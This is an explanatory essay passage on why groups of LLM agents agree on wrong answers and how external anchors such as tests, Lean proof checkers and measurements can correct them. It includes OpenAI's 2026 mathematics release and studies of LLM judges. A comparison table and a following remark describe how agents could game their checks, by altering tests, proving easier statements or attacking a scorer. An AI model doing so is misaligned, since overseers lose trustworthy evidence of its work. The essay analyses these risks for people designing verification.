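Such errors can arise without contact between agents. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured which wrong answers a model tends to give to each question, then simulated independent answers with the same tendencies. The simulated answers reproduced essentially all of the agreement behind wrong majorities for five open models, and 81% to 93% of it for GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions.

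Models from different companies share some of these errors too. In Ding's tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option in 10 of the 15 cases where both answered a science question incorrectly.

Private answers, anonymous votes and sparse connections can stop an agent from abandoning what it knows, but they can't correct a mistake that every agent brought into the group.

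## What does an outside source of truth add?

If nine agents all learned a bridge's opening date from the same misprint, a dated photograph of the opening ceremony could correct them. The photograph is an external anchor, a source of correction that does not depend on what the agents believe. Tests, measurements and proof checkers can also be external anchors.

### Why reports alone can't reveal a shared bias

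Suppose three agents give the opening dates of three bridges, which they all learned from the same old directory. In the first case, the directory lists the year each bridge opened.

| Bridge | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Actual opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Bridge | 1904 | 1904 | 1904 | 1904 |
| North Bridge | 1908 | 1908 | 1911 | 1908 |
| Quay Bridge | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 |

In the second case, the directory lists the year in which work began, and each bridge took three years to build.

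| Bridge | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Actual opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Bridge | 1904 | 1904 | 1904 | 1907 |
| North Bridge | 1908 | 1908 | 1911 | 1911 |
| Quay Bridge | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 | 1934 |

The votes are identical in both cases, so any rule that picks dates from the votes alone gives the same dates in both and must be wrong in at least one. A majority vote gets all three dates right in the first case and none in the second. Agent 3's dissenting answer about North Bridge is a mistake in the first case and the only correct answer in the second.

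A more sophisticated rule has the same problem, even if it takes into account the agents' confidence, their reasons or their predictions of one another's votes, as some of the polling rules in *Consensus is Not Verification* did. These are also reports from the agents, and they could be the same in both cases.

The argument also holds for probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the reports = odds before × (chance of the reports in case 1 / chance of the reports in case 2)

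If the reports are equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who starts out thinking the first case is three times as likely as the second should still think so after hearing from a thousand more agents that learned from the directory.

The only way out is an assumption that excludes one of the cases or makes it less likely. Known independence is the most useful one. Suppose three equally accurate agents answer yes/no questions, their errors are independent, and any two of them agree 68% of the time. If each is right with probability p, then

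p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

so p is either 0.8 or 0.2. If we also assume that the agents do better than chance, p must be 0.8. We have then measured their accuracy without knowing a single answer.

If the agents aren't independent, the same votes could come from a much less accurate group. For example, the agents might all follow a directory that is right only half the time, each reproducing its answer 80% of the time. Any two would still agree 68% of the time, but each would be right half the time.

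Other assumptions can help too, such as the "surprisingly popular" rule's assumption that a minority is informed. An operator who knows that the directory lists starting dates and that building took three years can easily correct the error. But operators usually learn such things from cases with known answers. The archivist in the earlier example could count her panel's effective votes only because she had 200 structures whose dates were certain.

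### How many answers need checking?

In the directory example, one dated photograph of any of the three bridges would be enough to tell the two cases apart, because the bias affects every bridge equally.

Errors that affect only some questions take more checks to find. If an operator checks n randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That is 10% after 30 checks and 1% after 300. This bound hardly depends on how many answers the group produces, so checking 300 answers is almost as informative for a million answers as for ten thousand. But it holds only if the answers are chosen at random. If the operator checks only the answers that are easy to look up, the error rate among the hard ones could be much higher.

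### A few truth seekers in a network

Checking can also help when only some members of the group do it. In *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, Hegselmann and Krause (2006) studied a society in which a few people look for the truth and everyone exchanges opinions. Their model resembles DeGroot's, except that people listen only to those whose opinions are close to their own. Truth seekers also feel a pull from the truth itself:

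new opinion = α × truth + (1 − α) × average of the opinions within range

Here α is the weight that a truth seeker gives to the truth. For everyone else, α is zero.

Hegselmann and Krause proved that if every member of a group has even a slight inclination towards the truth, the whole group reaches it, under fairly weak conditions on how members exchange opinions. They also proved that a single truth seeker can lead everyone to the truth under more restrictive conditions.

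The drawback of the second result is that the error can shrink slowly. Suppose 100 agents are all within range of one another and weigh all opinions equally. If every agent has α = 0.1, the group's average error halves every 6.6 rounds. Halving takes 69 rounds if only ten agents do, and about 690 if only one does.

A truth seeker's influence also depends on how far an opinion can be from other agents' own before they ignore it. If the truth seeker's estimate is 10%, everyone else's is 90%, and agents ignore opinions more than 20 points from their own, the others never take the truth seeker's estimate into account.

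Kurz and Rambau (2014), in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*, proved that truth seekers always reach the truth eventually, even when other members distract them. Before then, a truth seeker can get very close to the truth and temporarily move away when it comes within range of someone on the other side. The result holds only if influence runs both ways. If the other members influence a truth seeker but are never influenced by it, they can keep it away from the truth permanently.

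All of this assumes that the truth steadily influences those who seek it. *Opinion dynamics of social learning with a conflicting source* compares two ways of modelling that influence. In the version with more restricted access to the truth, adding truth seekers did little to bring the society closer to it.

### An illustration with drift

Hegselmann and Krause's agents have no bias of their own, whereas populations of LLM agents can drift towards a false claim simply by talking. The following invented example combines the two. Let m be the average belief in a false claim, so that the correct value is 0. Each round, conversation raises m by b, and an external anchor removes a fraction a of it:

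new m = m + b − a × m

The belief stops changing when the two effects cancel, which happens at m = b/a. If b/a is above 1, the belief rises to certainty. With the drift of 0.02 per round and the starting belief of 5% from the earlier drift example, the belief changes as follows:

| Round | No pull | Pull of 0.04 | Pull of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
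| 23 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 48 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Final level | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A fairly weak pull therefore keeps the belief at 0.2 instead of 1. It doesn't remove the error, because the drift continues.

If all agents read one another equally, the group's pull is the average of its members' pulls. In a population of 100, a pull of 0.1 could come from every agent giving the anchor a tenth of its weight, or from 20 agents giving it half. If only one agent relies on the anchor, even completely, the average is 0.01, which is weaker than the drift, so the other 99 end up certain of the falsehood. Without drift, that one agent would eventually lead them all to the truth. So one anchored agent is probably not enough in a population whose members share a bias.

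### Comparing anchors

Outside sources of truth differ in how independent they are of the agents, which questions they cover, what resources they require, and how easily an agent can satisfy them with a wrong answer.

| Anchor | Independence | Coverage | Cost | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Very high | Statements in a formal language | Cheap to run, costly to prepare | Prove an easier statement |
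| Software tests | High if the agents didn't write them | Behaviour that someone thought to test | Usually low | Handle only the tested cases, or alter the tests |
| Measurements | High | Quantities that an instrument can reach | Varies widely | Choose when and where to measure |
| Resolved forecasts | High | Events with a clear outcome | Low, but with a long wait | Pick easy or vaguely worded questions |
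| Authoritative records | Depends on who compiled them | Dates, laws, ownership and similar facts | Usually low | Cite a record of something slightly different |
| Expert review | Moderate, since experts can share an error | Almost any question | High | Write persuasively, or send more than experts can read |

Expert review can address the widest range of questions but is among the easiest sources to influence, especially if the expert reads the agents' answer before forming a view. A proof checker is very hard to influence but can't determine when a bridge was built. It therefore makes sense to break a question into parts and use the most independent outside source available for each. For example, an operator could use a test to check whether a program runs and ask an expert whether it meets the customer's needs.

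If an outside source of truth decides whether an agent succeeds, the agent has a reason to attack that source. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI scored a test.

### OpenAI's mathematics release

Mathematics has one of the most independent outside sources of truth. Mathematicians can write definitions, statements and proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a program checks every step. If a step doesn't follow, the program rejects the proof, regardless of how many agents or mathematicians believe it.

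On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, all written by an unreleased model, and it withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The three papers seemed to support one another but shared the same flaw, as three agents would if they had learned from the same misprint.

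Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers did. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a general warning OpenAI had given that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that papers with Lean code are safer. All three came from one error, and 55% of the papers had no code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper was more likely than not to be in one without code. The better reason to trust the code is that a complete Lean proof can't contain a step that fails because of a wrong sign.

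But Lean code is good evidence for a paper's main result only if the code states that result. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The example is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Lean would reject any proof of this statement, but a different mistake could produce a statement that is true and much easier to prove than the intended one.

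For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper gives Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, as its main theorem, but its code covers only a corollary. A reader who counted papers with Lean code would have overestimated how many main results a computer had checked.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the share with a complete Lean certificate as 42%. Four days after the release, they noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Another 14 papers had needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. In a post of 12 November, Xena also reported that many of the checks had not been done, but saw no reason to expect failures.

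Comparing statements can be a lot of work. A formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that nobody was known to have carefully checked them all, and calls the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but it is weaker evidence than a human check of what the definitions mean.

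Even running the checker can take a lot of computing power and memory. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, it produced 13 million lines of code. One person who tried to compile them ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a false proof.

Preparing a proof for Lean is getting cheaper, however. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how mathematicians can now formally verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model. Producing results is also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. As proofs become cheaper to write and check, more of the remaining work is deciding whether the formal statement is the one people care about.

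### Asking agents for their grounds

Most questions have no proof checker, so researchers have tried to make agents tie their claims to something more solid than one another's opinions. Wang and Yang designed the Grounded Debate Protocol for their medical agents. It works as follows:

1. Each agent makes a single claim that could turn out to be false.
2. It names a ground for the claim, such as a medical fact, a drug's target or a guideline.
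3. In the debate, it agrees with, disagrees with or extends a specific claim by another agent. To disagree, it must name a ground of its own.
4. It may change its answer only if another agent offers a more compelling ground or it finds a factual error in its own reasoning.

Under the protocol, 0.4% of the MedQA questions ended without two agents giving the same answer, compared with 15.2% after ordinary debate. The similarity of the agents' reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.91 on both question sets, whereas ordinary debate lowered it. The agents' explanations also covered a larger share of the points that experts consider important, 5.4 percentage points more than with ordinary debate.

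Accuracy was lower than with ordinary debate, by 2.4 points on both sets with Qwen and by 6.0 points with Llama. Each difference could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction.

The agents supply the grounds from memory and nobody looks them up, so the protocol is not an external anchor. Three agents could cite the same nonexistent guideline and agree more closely than before. The structured format does make errors easier to find. Among the 50 correct MedQA answers with the least similar reasoning, 12 involved contradictory facts under the protocol, compared with 2 after ordinary debate. Wang and Yang suggest that the format exposes contradictions that vague text would hide. A program or a person could then supply the missing anchor by looking up each ground in a medical reference.

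Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, tried something similar with models that grade writing. In one case, the judges gave scores above 9 out of 10 to a pitch for a for-profit school tutoring company in China. They praised its format and financial projections but missed that China had banned such businesses in 2021.

Their method has a judge write down what it knows about the subject before it sees the text, list its possible biases, write a scoring guide for that task, and then score the text. With this method, Claude 4.5 Opus noticed the ban and lowered its score from 9.3 to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave a 3.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave a 9.9. At least one judge therefore already knew about the ban but had not used that knowledge, much as agents in a hidden profile task fail to mention a fact they hold.

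Across 100 writing tasks, the correlation between the judges' scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for texts by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for texts by a large Qwen model. Song and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the earlier agreement was an illusion, which arose because the judges all rewarded polish. They acknowledge that they can't say which method is more accurate, because they had no human ratings to compare with.

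They argue that the fall isn't just noise, because agreement rose by 0.22 on education tasks and 0.27 on academic ones, and fell by 0.06 on literature. The changes in the remaining subjects were reportedly between those extremes. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall result, because no subject shows a drop nearly as large.

The scoring guide also had a large effect. When each judge wrote its own guide, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.25. Giving the judges the same five headings, such as content and style, raised them to 0.54 and 0.70, even though each judge still wrote its own criteria. High agreement between judges can therefore come partly from sharing the same headings.

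### False anchors

Some sources look like anchors but depend on the group's own beliefs. To identify them, it helps to ask whether a source's result would change if the truth were different but the agents' beliefs were the same, and whether it would stay the same if only the agents' beliefs changed. For a dated photograph of a bridge's opening, the answer to both is yes.

**Pages that agents wrote.** The web page that an agent wrote from the blurred scan, for example, would have given 1932 if the agents had believed 1932, so it adds no evidence for their opinion. An operator can reduce the risk of relying on such pages by using documents from before the agents began writing about the subject, or by tracing each page to its source. Several websites that rely on one guidebook count as one source.

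**Models as judges.** Judges from different companies aren't necessarily independent, since they can miss the same flaw, as they did in the pitch for the tutoring company. Averages can also hide disagreement about individual texts. Song and colleagues found that their three judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual texts had a correlation of only 0.72. A developer can use the higher correlation as evidence that the judges can separate good models from bad ones. The lower one is more relevant to a user who wants to know whether a particular answer is right, although it measures only how much the judges agree.

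A citation shows only that an agent named a source. The source may not exist, or it may discuss a different bridge. If the first agent cites it wrongly and eight others repeat the citation without opening the source, the answer looks well documented. A useful check is to have someone who hasn't seen the group's answer open the source and report the date it gives. Asking "Does this source support 1923?" is a weaker check because it encourages the reader to look for a way to say yes.

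A faulty anchor can also do lasting harm. If the agents in the earlier illustration give a weight of 0.1 to a source that assigns the false claim a probability of 0.6, their belief in the claim settles at 0.6 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.8. Doubling the weight lowers this only to 0.7, and no weight can bring it below 0.6, because a larger weight reduces the effect of drift but not the anchor's own error.

### Questions with no timely answer

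Nobody can check today whether a forecast for 2060 is right, and there may never be a test that settles a moral dispute. Parts of such questions can still be checked against an outside source. Whether a city should close a bridge to cars depends partly on values, but also on how many cars use it, which someone can count.

For forecasts, an operator can test the same agents on questions that resolve within weeks. A good record is encouraging, though it may reveal little about how well they forecast events decades away. The operator can also check immediately whether the forecasts are consistent. If a group gives a 40% chance that something will happen by 2035 and a 30% chance that it will happen by 2040, at least one number is wrong. Passing such a check is weak evidence of accuracy, since consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

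When agents have no outside source of truth to check against, there is a good case for keeping their disagreements visible. Suppose nine agents forecast whether a new technology will be in wide use by 2050. In one group, every agent forecasts 30%. In another, six agents forecast 10% because they expect a shortage of a rare metal, and three forecast 70% because they expect a substitute. Both groups average 30%, but the user learns what to watch for only from the second. If a substitute appears in 2030, the user can move towards 70%. If the second group had first talked until every agent forecast 30%, that information might have been lost.

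In ethics, a disagreement may reflect values that people actually hold. Song and colleagues advise accepting disagreement in subjective fields, because nothing settles whether a horror story should aim for dread or psychological ambiguity. Wan and colleagues object that research on agent debate has mostly measured consistency and has lacked a test of whether different viewpoints survive the discussion. A group of agents advising a hospital on a contested question could give the impression that only one reasonable view exists, when the agents agree only because their developers trained the same preferences into them.

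Disagreements are worth keeping when each side gives a reason that the other side hasn't answered. But two copies of a model may differ only because of randomness in how they generate text, in which case a user gains nothing from reading both. It would also be misleading to keep presenting a view after a measurement has refuted the factual claims behind it.

Users often need a decision anyway. Courts handle this by letting the majority decide the case while the judges who disagree publish their reasons. The ruling takes effect immediately, and a later court can return to the dissent if circumstances or opinions change. A group of agents could likewise give its majority answer along with the strongest minority position and the evidence that would favour it.
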